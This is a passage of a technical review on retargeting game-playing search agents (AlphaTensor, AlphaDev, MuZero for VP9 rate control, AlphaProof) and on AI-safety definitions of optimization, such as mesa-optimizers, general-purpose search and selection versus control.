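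Fawzi and colleagues present AlphaTensor as flexible, and it did work on other problems, though each required further engineering. One was circular convolution, a way of combining two lists of numbers, in arithmetic modulo 17. For this problem they split each move into three, gave the network extra inputs, added penalties for writing the same solution in different ways, and trained a separate agent for each size. AlphaTensor found the best possible method for lists of 2, 4 and 8 numbers. The researchers then recognised the Fourier transform in its answers and worked out the general formula themselves.

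## Case reports: AlphaDev, video compression and AlphaProof

DeepMind has also adapted AlphaZero and MuZero to write short programs, compress video and prove theorems. In each project, the engineers kept the basic search method, gave it a new objective and described in their papers what else they had to change.

### AlphaDev

Routines that sort three to five numbers run extremely often because routines for longer lists call them repeatedly. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) turned writing such routines into a single-player game in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*. Their agent, AlphaDev, extends AlphaZero.

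- The position is the program written so far, together with the contents of memory and of the processor's registers (its small, fast storage slots) after running that program on test inputs.
- A move adds one assembly instruction, the most basic kind of command, such as copying or comparing two numbers.
- The reward combines correctness, judged by comparing the program's outputs with the right answers, and speed. For speed, the researchers either penalized each added instruction or measured the running time.

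AlphaDev's network has two value outputs, one for correctness and one for running time. This worked much better than a single value output when the objective was actual running time. Because the search used the predicted times, AlphaDev had to time fewer than 0.002 percent of the programs it generated.

### One instruction fewer

The best human-designed routines for sorting short lists are sorting networks, which put two numbers in order at each step. Justine (2023) shows that a step normally takes four instructions. One copies a number that is about to be overwritten, one compares the two numbers, and two copy a number only if the comparison has a certain result. Sorting three numbers takes three steps, or 12 instructions. Loading the numbers takes three more and storing them another three, for a total of 18.

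AlphaDev found a routine that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions, which Mankowitz and colleagues list in their supplement. In this example, it sorts 9, 7 and 4 using four registers called P, Q, R and S.

| | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load the second number into S | S = 7 |
| 2 | Load the third number into R | R = 4 |
| 3 | Load the third number into Q | Q = 4 |
| 4 | Compare Q with S | Q is smaller |
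| 5 | If Q was not smaller, copy S to R | none |
| 6 | If Q was smaller, copy S to Q | Q = 7 |
| 7 | Copy Q to S | S = 7 |
| 8 | Load the first number into P | P = 9 |
| 9 | Compare S with P | S is smaller |
| 10 | If S was not smaller, copy P to S | none |
| 11 | If S was smaller, copy P to Q | Q = 9 |
| 12 | Store Q in third place | 9 |
| 13 | Compare P with R | P is larger |
| 14 | If P was not larger, copy R to S | none |
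| 15 | If P was larger, copy R to P | P = 4 |
| 16 | Store S in second place | 7 |
| 17 | Store P in first place | 4 |

The last step, instructions 13 to 15, needs no extra copy because AlphaDev's routine compares the 4 in R with the original first number, 9, which is still in P. A sorting network would compare the 4 with the 7 in S, and would first have to save a copy of one of them.

This works for any three numbers. R holds the smaller of the second and third numbers, so the smaller of P and R is the smallest of all three. If R is the smallest, S already holds the middle number. If P is the smallest, R is the middle number, and instruction 14 copies it to S.

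### Program length and speed

The table compares AlphaDev's programs with the human benchmarks. The last three routines accept lists of varying length, so they need branches, points where the program chooses between sequences of instructions. The correlations come from collections of correct programs of different lengths. The time savings come from separate runs that rewarded measured speed instead of program length.

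| Routine | Instructions, human | Instructions, AlphaDev | Correlation of length with running time | Time saved when rewarded for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 numbers | 18 | 17 | 1.00 | not reported |
| 4 numbers | 28 | 28 | 1.00 | not reported |
| 5 numbers | 46 | 42 | 0.98 | not reported |
| up to 3 numbers | 33 | 21 | 0.65 | 3.9% |
| up to 4 numbers | 66 | 37 | −0.02 | 5.3% |
| up to 5 numbers | 115 | 63 | −0.68 | 5.8% |

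Length is a good substitute for running time in programs without branches, but it can be a poor one when there are branches. Among the programs for up to five numbers, the longer ones tended to be faster. On a problem from a programming contest, AlphaDev's program had 29 instructions and the human one had 13, yet AlphaDev's took 12 percent less time because it avoided slow multiplications. A reward for short programs would not have steered the search toward AlphaDev's program.

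The researchers translated AlphaDev's routines for sorting three, four and five numbers into C++, and the maintainers of libc++, a widely used standard library for that language, adopted them, the first change to those routines in over a decade. The new versions were up to about 70 percent faster for five numbers and about 1.7 percent faster for lists of more than 250,000 numbers. The gain on long lists depended on the processor and the type of number, and for decimal numbers on an Intel chip, the new library was 1.2 percent slower at the largest size tested. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) also reports limited benefits for quicksort, a standard method for sorting long lists, when the input is in random order.

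The deleted copy probably explains little of the speedup. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both the new trick and the absence of branches, but sorting networks had no branches before AlphaDev either. zeux (2023), a programmer, tested the deletion and found that it made no difference to speed. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, explain that modern processors carry out such a copy by relabelling registers, which takes up some space and decoding capacity but no computing unit. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) gives a plain C++ routine that compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, but ran faster. In single test runs, AlphaDev's routine took 6 percent longer with one compiler and 24 percent longer with another.

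AlphaDev also produced a routine for decoding numbers in Google's Protocol Buffer format. For single values, it was about three times as fast as the human benchmark. Mankowitz and Michi (2023) report in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* that AlphaDev made part of a hashing function, which computers use to look up data, 30 percent faster, and that Google released the result in its open-source library Abseil.

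### Sorting routines without a learned agent

Mankowitz and colleagues built AlphaDev-S to test whether the learned agent was necessary. It makes random changes to a program and usually keeps those that improve it. They gave it at least as much computing time as AlphaDev. Starting from an empty program, it did not find the shortest routines, and it found no correct routine for lists of varying length. Starting from a good sorting network, it matched AlphaDev on three, four and five numbers and used less computation. On lists of varying length, AlphaDev's programs were faster even when AlphaDev-S had this head start.

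But the two programs had different objectives on those lists. AlphaDev optimized running time with the help of its learned predictions. Timing every changed program would have been too slow for AlphaDev-S, so it optimized length, and the researchers then picked its fastest program. For lists of up to five numbers, length was a misleading guide to running time. AlphaDev's advantage might therefore come more from its predictions of running time than from its way of searching. A random search with the same predictions would help separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't report one.

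Ullrich and Hack later used a systematic search with hand-written rules and no training. The most useful rule counts how many different orderings of the numbers a partial program still has to sort. The table shows Ullrich and Hack's account of how long each method took to find a routine. AlphaDev ran on a cluster of Google's TPUs, while Ullrich and Hack used a notebook computer.

| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
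|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDev | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | about 17.5 hours |
| AlphaDev-S, starting from a sorting network | 0.4 seconds | 0.6 seconds | about 5.8 hours |
| Ullrich and Hack | 0.1 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 11 minutes |

A simple measure of progress replaced the value network, as in the random walks that overtook AlphaTensor. Choosing that measure required knowledge of sorting, and the general-purpose solvers that Ullrich and Hack tried found no program that sorts more than three numbers. Their method also handles only programs without branches.

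For three numbers, the search lists all 5,602 of the shortest programs. Changing the objective from length to speed is then easy, because a user can time them all and keep the fastest without retraining anything. But this approach misses any longer program that is faster.

### MuZero and video compression

A VP9 video encoder decides how much detail to keep in each frame by choosing a number from 0 to 255, where lower numbers give better quality but use more data. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) trained MuZero to make these choices. The task was to get the best quality without exceeding a target bitrate, the amount of data per second of video. This takes planning, because data used on a quiet opening is not available for an action scene at the end.

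MuZero maximizes a single number, while this objective has a constraint. A standard solution is to maximize

quality − λ · (bitrate − target)

and adjust λ, the price of each extra unit of data, until the constraint holds. But the right price differs between videos and between targets. When Mandhane and colleagues tried this method, it was hard to tune and the results were poor. The agent needed on average more than three times as much data as VP9's standard software, libvpx, for the same quality. It also came within 5 percent of the target bitrate in fewer than 1 percent of cases.

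The agent therefore competed against its own past results. For each combination of video and target bitrate, the training program stores running averages of the quality and the overshoot, the amount by which the bitrate exceeds the target. A new attempt scores +1 if it beats these averages and −1 if it doesn't. If either the new attempt or the past average exceeds the target, the smaller overshoot wins. Otherwise, the higher quality wins.

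For example, suppose the target is 500 kilobits per second and past attempts average 510 kilobits per second and 38 decibels of quality. A new attempt at 495 kilobits per second and 37 decibels scores +1, because it meets the target and the average did not. The stored averages then move nine-tenths of the way to the new result, to 496.5 and 37.1. The next attempt must stay within 500 kilobits per second and exceed 37.1 decibels to score +1 again, so the standard rises as the agent improves.

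This scoring makes the task resemble a board game, with results of −1 and +1 that mean the same thing for easy and difficult videos. However, the value network then learns to predict whether an attempt will beat the agent's earlier ones, which does not measure how good the video will look.

Mandhane and colleagues tested the agent on 3,062 five-second clips, each at nine target bitrates. A second version, called "augmented", gets a small extra reward for using less data.

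| | libvpx | MuZero | MuZero, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data saved at equal quality (PSNR) | – | 4.72% | 6.28% |
| Data saved at equal quality (VMAF) | – | 0.53% | 1.88% |
| Cases above the target bitrate | 64% | 20% | 16% |

The reward measures quality with PSNR, which is based on the average squared error of the pixels. Most of the saving disappears under VMAF, which is meant to reflect how viewers perceive quality. Mandhane and colleagues suggest using VMAF in the reward instead, which would mean training a new agent.

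The finished agent doesn't search, so editing the search would not be enough to give it a new objective. Encoding has to be fast, so the agent uses the choice with the highest policy prior for each frame. During training, MuZero ran 200 simulations per decision, and these affect the finished agent only through what the network learned from them.

The agent accepts one kind of new objective, a different target bitrate, without retraining, because its network is objective-conditioned and takes the target as an input. The network was trained on five bitrates between 256 and 768 kilobits per second. Four of the nine test bitrates fell between the training values, and none fell outside the training range.

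The network also predicts the video's final quality and bitrate, and the quality and size of the latest frame. Mandhane and colleagues found these extra predictions crucial, because without them the learned model did not capture the encoding process well enough for the search. In principle, a search could combine the predicted quality and bitrate into a new objective, as KataGo does with its predicted scores, but Mandhane and colleagues don't report trying this.

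### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which searches for mathematical proofs written for the proof checker Lean. A position consists of the statements still to be proved and the facts available. A move is a tactic, a short command that carries out a proof step, such as splitting a claim into cases. AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic, so its value network estimates how many steps remain.

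A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates values. The search follows AlphaZero's selection rule, except when a tactic splits a goal into several parts that all have to be proved. It then concentrates on the part that looks hardest and backs up that part's value. Such splits resemble the opponent's turns in chess, where the search also has to prepare for the worst case.

The researchers first trained the network on code and mathematical text, then on proofs written by people. For the main training, a language model translated about 1 million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, many of them different or faulty versions of the same problem. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement and learned from its successes. This training took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one chip running for one day), and the translation took another 100,000.

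Each theorem is a new goal, and AlphaProof can start on it without retraining because the statement is part of the network's input and Lean can check a proof of any statement. To look for a disproof, the program replaces the statement with its negation and runs the same search. This reverses the goal, but the network can handle it because the negation is another statement of the kind it trained on. In Misère Hex, by contrast, the new goal appeared only in the scoring rule, and the search lost every game.

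The networks still matter a great deal. The final agent solved about 30 percent of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with 300 simulations. Earlier versions solved a smaller share even with far more search.

### Training on variants of one problem

When a long search fails, AlphaProof can train further on the problem, which Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. The language model Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps. For a claim about all whole numbers, a variant might cover only even numbers. Gemini uses promising variants as examples for writing more, and after up to 15 rounds there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on these variants and the original problem, using the same method as the main training.

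Each solved variant improves the prior and the value network for this kind of problem. The search code stays the same, but the search now tries different tactics first and scores unfinished proofs differently. Hubert and colleagues compared this training on variants with longer searches, using past IMO problems (excluding geometry) and problems from the undergraduate Putnam competition.

| Method | Average compute per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
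|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search alone | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

After training on variants, AlphaProof solved problems that it had not solved with 12 TPU-hours of search. But even the shorter training used 100 times as much compute as the longest search in the table, so the results don't show which method is better with equal compute. The benefit also depended on the subject. With this training, AlphaProof solved 76 percent of the IMO number theory problems and 20 percent of the combinatorics problems.

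At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest, after two to three days of such training on each. It did not solve the two combinatorics problems. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system that solved the geometry problem, it scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score. People had translated the problems into Lean, and Gemini had proposed candidate answers for problems that asked for one.

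Adapting AlphaProof to one problem takes 500 TPU-days, about 0.6 percent of the 80,000 used for the original training. This is encouraging for retargeting trained agents, but the conditions were favourable. Gemini could supply easier versions of the task, and Lean could check each attempt automatically. The objective was also still to find a short proof, as in the original training. Finding the proof that students could follow most easily would require a new way of scoring proofs, and the old value estimates would no longer fit the objective.

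### What the projects reused and retrained

The table adds AlphaTensor for comparison.

| System | Reused | Redesigned | Retrained | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | selection rule, learning from its own searches | sampled moves, network for tensors, artificial examples | whole network, from scratch | about a week, with 1,600 processes playing games |
| AlphaDev | search, most training settings | inputs, limits on moves, second value output | whole network, from scratch | up to 2 days, on up to 16 TPU cores for learning and 512 actors playing games |
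| MuZero for video | search (in training only), learned model | reward, inputs, extra predictions | whole network, from scratch | 15 hours on 6 TPUs and 3,000 processor cores |
| AlphaProof | selection rule, learning from its own searches | language-model network, sampled tactics, handling of subgoals | whole network, then again for hard problems | 180,000 TPU-days, plus 50 to 500 per hard problem |

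The costs are not directly comparable, because the projects used different generations of chips. They also exclude the engineers' time, which may have been the larger expense for the smaller projects. In every case the search was the easy part to carry over, and the engineers built and trained a new network around it.

The video and proof agents can pursue some new goals without retraining, but both had trained on many goals of the same kind and received the goal as an input. None of the papers reports giving a trained agent's search a different kind of objective while keeping its networks unchanged.

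We also can't estimate from these cases how often such adaptations succeed. All four come from DeepMind, and a project that fails is much less likely to become a paper. The failures we know about were reported alongside successes. For example, the first reward tried for video compression gave poor results even after several rounds of tuning. If Mandhane and colleagues had stopped there, MuZero's difficulties with the task might never have been published.

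## Conceptual arguments: in what sense these agents are optimizers

AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaProof kept AlphaZero's search method but used new networks. Whether this makes the search the optimizer and the networks replaceable parts depends on what "optimizer" means, and AI safety researchers have proposed definitions that give different answers for these agents.

### Search over an explicit objective

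*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Planning algorithms fit this definition, but a bottle cap doesn't because it runs no search, even though it reliably keeps water in the bottle. The definition concerns internal structure, so winning many games does not by itself make a system an optimizer.

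Hubinger and colleagues count the best programs for Go, chess and shogi as optimizers, and describe them as "hard-coded Monte-Carlo tree search with learned heuristics". AlphaZero clearly fits, because it searches through moves and its objective is written in the code that scores finished games. MuZero is a harder case, at least in board games, because its search never uses the scoring code and its learned model predicts no rewards there. The search maximizes only the output of the value network, so MuZero qualifies only if a value network counts as an explicit objective.

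Most of the paper is about mesa-optimizers, which are learned algorithms that are themselves optimizers. AlphaZero's tree search isn't one, because programmers wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that hard-coded search might make it less useful for a network to learn its own search. Evidence of lookahead inside one of Leela's networks, which was built to guide a tree search, is a reason to doubt this suggestion.

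A program can also satisfy the definition while hardly pursuing the objective in its code. When Soemers and colleagues combined networks trained on Hex with the scoring rule for Misère Hex, the program lost every game. It searched, and it explicitly represented the misère objective, but an observer inferring its goal from its moves would probably have guessed ordinary Hex. Hubinger and colleagues call a goal inferred this way the behavioral objective, and expect it to follow from whatever objective the search actively uses. One could reply that the Hex program's search was actively using the value network, not the scoring rule, but this also depends on treating the value network as an objective.

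### Objective, estimate or heuristic

AlphaZero uses its value network's output as a provisional estimate of the game's result. This estimate can be mistaken, unlike an objective, which sets the standard for everything else. Suppose the network rates a position at +0.9, but the opponent can give checkmate on the next move. The search finds the mate, backs up −1 and lowers the position's average value. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau, 2023) also describes the network's output as an estimate. The search improves play only if the estimates are accurate for the positions in its tree, and their accuracy depends on which positions the network was trained on.

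MuZero can't make this correction in a board game. If its network overrates a lost position, a deeper search replaces that value with other outputs of the same network. These may be more accurate, but only further training can compare them with a real result. Once training ends, the value network therefore functions as an objective, although it began as an estimate.

Another view is that the network is a cache that stores answers a longer search would have found. A comment on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) describes the heuristics in agents like AlphaGo as distilled from the output of the search, which directly maximizes reward. Adding a cache to a function makes it faster without changing what it computes. On this view, AlphaZero optimizes the result of the game, and errors in the network only slow it down, because more search would correct them.

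Comparing AlphaZero's learned value function to a cache works well as long as the objective stays the same. But when programmers change a function, they have to clear its cache, because it still holds the old function's results. Clearing AlphaZero's cache would leave the search with no evaluations in the middle of a game, and refilling it would require retraining.

AlphaZero's value network does more than a heuristic in the classic sense, because it changes which move the program plays at any feasible search budget. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide where to look next. If that estimate never exceeds the true distance, it affects how long the search takes but not the length of the route it finds.

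One way to tell these roles apart is to change one component and see whether the moves change. In the opening, a new scoring rule would barely change AlphaZero's moves, while a new value network could change them completely. Two moves before the end, when most simulations reach a finished game, the scoring rule would matter more. The value network is trained to estimate the result, but it functions as the search's objective wherever the search can't reach a result, and as a heuristic near the end of the game.

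Watching the program play is less informative. Go programs trained only to win tend to give up points once they are ahead, which suggests that they pursue victory rather than territory. But this doesn't show whether the behaviour comes from the scoring code or from an accurate value network, because either would produce it.

### Search that accepts any goal

A stricter definition requires the search to work for many goals. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) describes general-purpose search as a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it or scores well on it. The post's example is Benito, whose job has included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and building a prototype of an office.

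AlphaZero meets only half of this definition. Its search accepts any scoring rule, but it usually won't return a good plan for a new rule if its networks were trained on the original one. MuZero meets neither half, because its search doesn't accept a scoring rule. To change its objective, an engineer would have to replace the value network and, in Atari, also the predicted rewards.

johnswentworth anticipates the worry that efficient search needs specialized heuristics, and replies that heuristics tend to depend on the environment but not on the goal. Straight-line distance, for example, helps to plan a drive between almost any two towns. Some heuristics can even be generated automatically by ignoring constraints. Ignoring the walls of a maze turns the shortest path into a straight line, whose length can then guide a search of the real maze.

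But straight-line distance depends on both the current place and the destination, so the goal is one of its inputs. AlphaZero's value network takes only the position as input, which makes it more like a table of distances to one particular town.

A corridor of numbered cells shows what happens when such a table is out of date. A* starts at cell 0 and always examines the cell with the lowest sum of steps taken and estimated steps remaining. If the destination is cell −10 and the estimates are right, it examines 10 cells before reaching it. Suppose instead that it uses a table made for a destination at +10. Cells 1 to 10 all have a sum of 10, while cell −1 has a sum of 12, so the search first goes to the old destination. It then spreads out in both directions and examines about 29 cells in total before reaching −10. The outdated table roughly triples the work in this corridor, but in chess,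 where each position has about 35 moves, a similar detour could exceed any possible search budget.

Some of what AlphaZero-style networks learn seems to depend mainly on the environment. The earlier layers of Soemers and colleagues' Hex network, for example, probably remained useful when the goal changed to Misère Hex. The final value estimates depend on both the environment and the goal. When Tamassia and Böhmer moved the openings in a maze but kept the goal in the same corner, these estimates misled the standard search.

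AlphaProof comes closest to general-purpose search, because it can attempt any statement that Lean can express. KataGo accepts a much narrower range of goals through its komi input. The definition sets no minimum for how broad the range must be or how often the plan must succeed.

It may be too broad in another way. In a comment on the post, Oliver Sourbut points out that it seems to cover inverting a matrix to fit a line to data, which solves a whole class of problems without weighing any alternatives. Similarly, MuZero's video encoder accepts any target bitrate within its range and returns suitable settings, but the finished agent does no tree search.

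### Steering towards a target

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines optimization by its effects. An optimizing system tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations, the basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target configurations, and continues to do so when disturbed. The definition covers the whole physical system, which for a chess program includes the board and the opponent as well as the computer.

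AlphaZero and MuZero both qualify as optimizers. Against most opponents, they steer the game from a huge variety of positions into the small set in which they have won. Removing a piece is a considerable disturbance, yet Leela's odds bots still beat grandmasters after starting a knight down. A strong network without tree search also qualifies, though it wins from a smaller range of positions. Whether a program qualifies depends on how reliably it wins from different positions, not on whether its search uses the real rules or a learned model.

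The basin also depends on the opponent, however. From an empty board, KataGo beats nearly any human but often loses to the adversary trained to exploit it. Measuring the basin therefore requires choosing opponents, just as measuring an Elo rating does.

Flint treats retargetability as a separate property, which a system has if a microscopic change gives it a different target while it remains an optimizing system. Changing a few memory registers can make a robot carry a vase to a new place. A ball rolling into a valley has no such registers. A tree is in between, because making it grow leaves of a different shape would require the same genetic change in all its cells.

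AlphaZero looks as easy to retarget as the robot but behaves more like the tree. Its scoring rule is a few characters of code, but changing them had no useful effect in Misère Hex. The old objective is also spread across the network's parameters, and nobody knows a small edit that would replace it there. KataGo does resemble the robot when the new target is another komi value, because changing one number is enough to retarget it.

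This definition has its own difficulties. *Defining optimization* notes that one could describe any outcome as the one a system was optimizing for. Requiring the target to be small compared with the basin rules out some trivial cases, but the definition doesn't specify how small. Many objectives can also be met to different degrees. A program that tries to finish with as many pawns as possible has no target set until someone picks a threshold, such as at least five pawns.

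### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) argues that the word "optimizer" mixes up two kinds of process. A selection process, such as an algorithm that tests many designs on a computer, can try many options and get feedback on each, and is judged only by its final choice. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path through the world, and every step counts.

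A chess program is a controller with a selection process inside it. It plays each game only once, but before each move it tries many continuations. Demski counts this search as selection even when its evaluations are approximate, so AlphaZero and MuZero are both controllers of this kind. MuZero's video encoder, which stops searching after training, is only a controller.

The distinction between selection and control helps describe what goes wrong under a new objective. A selection process can find moves that score well in its own model while the controller that relies on it plays badly in the real game. Husna and Müller saw a mild version of this when KataGo's longer searches switched from a winning move to a losing one. AlphaZero's model of the rules is exact, so the gap between a move's score and its real result comes from errors in its evaluations. In MuZero, wrong predictions about what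 follows a move can widen that gap.

The search also involves a control problem. Each simulation uses up part of the budget, so the program has to choose which position to evaluate next. The policy prior largely determines that choice, so an outdated prior can do harm even when every evaluation is correct.

Demski suspects that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two classes of system, and that game-playing programs need both. If so, the question of whether AlphaZero is a selector or a controller has no single answer.

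### Where to draw the boundary

Specifying which system a definition applies to resolves part of the disagreement. The narrowest system contains only AlphaZero's search code and the rules of the game. The trained agent also includes the networks, and the widest system adds the training process.

| Definition | Search code and rules | Trained agent | Agent and training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | optimizer, even if it plays badly | optimizer | optimizer; training also searches for good parameters |
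| johnswentworth | accepts any scoring rule, but finds good plans only in small games | accepts any scoring rule, but rarely finds good plans for a new one | accepts many objectives, after retraining |
| Flint | steers weakly, easy to retarget | steers strongly, hard to retarget | steers strongly, slow to retarget |
| Demski | selection inside a weak controller | selection inside a strong controller | selection of parameters, which produces the controller |

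The narrowest system is an optimizer by the first definition and the easiest of the three to retarget, but it plays chess poorly. Adding the networks makes it a strong player but ties it to one objective. Adding the training process makes it possible to retarget the system again, as Tomašev and colleagues showed with chess variants. However, learning a new objective takes hours or days, while someone can type one into the narrowest system in a minute.

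MuZero has no equivalent of the narrowest system. Without its networks, its search has neither positions to explore nor values to compare.

If we draw the system's boundary widely enough to include its engineers, the claim of flexibility can become too easy, because almost any software is then retargetable. AlphaTensor's engineers, for example, chose its inputs and had to add earlier moves to them before it could optimize for running time.

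Hubinger and colleagues also point out that optimization can happen during training, which can find a highly tuned set of responses, or when the trained system runs and searches for good responses itself. AlphaZero does both, and its networks learn from its searches and guide later ones. There is therefore no unique way to divide the credit between the search and the networks, even when the code separates them perfectly.

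### Does strong play need search?

These definitions matter partly because researchers disagree about how future AI systems will work internally. One side expects capable systems to contain a search that can accept new goals, in which case researchers could hope to find that search and give it a better goal. The other side thinks that learned heuristics need less computation, and that competence may not divide into a search and a goal.

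Hubinger and colleagues support the first side with a simple model. Suppose a system faces N situations, each of which needs a completely different response. Training supplies P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the number of candidate policies. The system itself supplies x bits in every situation by searching, and it costs f(x) bits of training to produce a system that can do so. The total applied to each situation is

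(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 100 and f(x) is x². The total is highest at x = 1 with 2 situations and at x = 5 with 10. With 20, the total is highest when the entire training budget goes to the ability to search. Search is more useful in more varied environments because it can concentrate on the situation at hand.

In AlphaZero, f(x) is close to zero because programmers supplied the search, so the model implies that AlphaZero should search as much as computing time allows. But the model assumes that nothing learned in one situation helps in another. In chess and Go, positions within each game have a lot in common, which is why a better network can replace so much search.

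The opposite extreme is a game in which each final position is a win or a loss independently of its neighbours, like those in the early work on lookahead pathology. A network could memorize results in such a game but couldn't generalize from them, so playing a large enough one would require search. The dispute is about how closely real tasks resemble chess or these artificial games.

Hubinger and colleagues also conjectured that a network trained to play chess well without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like search internally. Ruoss and colleagues have trained a strong chess network that plays without tree search, and other studies found signs of lookahead inside Leela Chess Zero's network. These results fit the conjecture but don't confirm it, because both networks learned from the output of search programs and nobody has shown that they depend on internal search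 for most of their strength.

Another argument for search is that training favours compact solutions, and a general method of finding plans takes less space than a separate response to every problem. Ivan Vendrov, commenting on johnswentworth's post, objects that common training methods favour networks with small parameters, which need not be short programs. Vendrov adds that if compactness mattered that much, a language model such as GPT-3 should be compressible by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice performance fell sharply beyond a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq replies that a factor of two is already substantial. AlphaZero can't settle this disagreement, because its designers put the search outside the network.

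A third argument, from johnswentworth, starts from the fact that search is recursive. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, you can first plan a drive to Sacramento, and a search that accepts any destination can handle both tasks. AlphaZero's search is also recursive, but every subproblem has the same goal of winning from the new position, so the recursion doesn't require a search that accepts different goals. AlphaProof's tactics, by contrast, can split a theorem into new statements to prove, and its network takes each statement as an input. The argument seems to hold where subproblems have different goals, though engineers designed this structure into AlphaProof, so training didn't have to discover it.

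The first argument for heuristics is that a trained network produces an answer at once, while a search uses computing power on every alternative it considers. Hubinger and colleagues accept that this usually favours heuristics when developers use far more computing power to train a system than to run it. Heuristics may also largely determine what a search finds, because they determine which options it considers. AlphaTensor is the clearest example. Its search can never choose a move that its network didn't propose, so giving it a new goal doesn't help if the network doesn't propose the moves that goal requires.

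AlphaZero and MuZero also support the claim that an agent's competence doesn't divide neatly between search and learned components. Their code separates search from evaluation more cleanly than one could expect in a purely learned system, but Hamrick and colleagues found that MuZero played far worse using search without its learned prior than using the prior without search. Finding the part that searches would therefore not be enough to retarget such an agent.

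AlphaZero trained on one objective, however, so nothing in its training favoured heuristics that work for several objectives. johnswentworth expects general heuristics only in systems that face varied problems, and MuZero did handle new target positions after training on many others. AlphaZero's failures are therefore evidence against the claim that explicit search is enough for flexibility, but much weaker evidence about systems trained on thousands of different goals.

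### Retargeting as a cost

One can treat retargetability as a matter of degree, measured by how much computing a new objective would take. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, suggests a way to divide that computing. Direct optimization works out an answer when a problem arises, as tree search does. Amortized optimization learns from a set of solved problems and reuses what it learned on many later ones. Agents like AlphaGo combine the two, so an engineer can put the computing for a new objective into simulations, training or both.

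Suppose an old network needs n₁ simulations per move to reach some standard under the new objective, and a retrained one needs n₂. If retraining costs as much as T simulations, it pays off after

T / (n₁ − n₂) moves

For example, let n₁ be a million, n₂ a thousand and T ten billion. Retraining then takes less computation in total once the program has made about 10,000 moves, or played 250 games if it makes 40 moves in each. Longer search is therefore better for analysing a single position, and retraining is better for running a public server.

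This approach doesn't require a single dividing line, but it does need a standard of comparison, because any agent can be retargeted by discarding its networks and starting again. A useful measure is the amount of training needed to adapt the old agent, divided by the amount needed to train a new one to the same level. A ratio near 0 means that nearly everything carried over, and a ratio above 1 means that the old agent was a handicap. By this measure, the 11×11 Hex network was a good starting point for Misère Hex, but the Diagonal Hex networks were a bad one for ordinary Hex, since they usually lost to networks trained from scratch.

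The ratio depends on the pair of objectives as well as the agent. KataGo can change to a nearby komi without further training, but it needed fine-tuning for kill-all Go. Giving an agent one overall score would require choosing and weighting a set of objectives, and those choices could determine the result. The ratio also depends on the standard of play required, because a method that reaches amateur strength with little compute may never reach master strength.

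Simulations and training aren't always interchangeable, either. Conjecture argues that with enough computing power, a tree search can depart arbitrarily far from its earlier behaviour. This is true of AlphaZero in principle, because its search could eventually reach every finished game. But if MuZero's learned model no longer represents a spare pawn, no number of simulations will recover it, so an objective that depends on that pawn requires more training. Measuring only computation also leaves out the work of specifying the objective, which for AlphaTensor included finding a reliable way to time programs on a chip whose speed kept changing.

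The most serious objection is that the amount of computing needed to redirect an agent to a new objective doesn't describe how the agent behaves with less. A Go program that relies on random playouts and AlphaZero with its old value network might need the same additional computing to reach a given standard on the new objective. With too few simulations, however, the Go program will pursue the new objective clumsily, while AlphaZero will pursue the old one skilfully.
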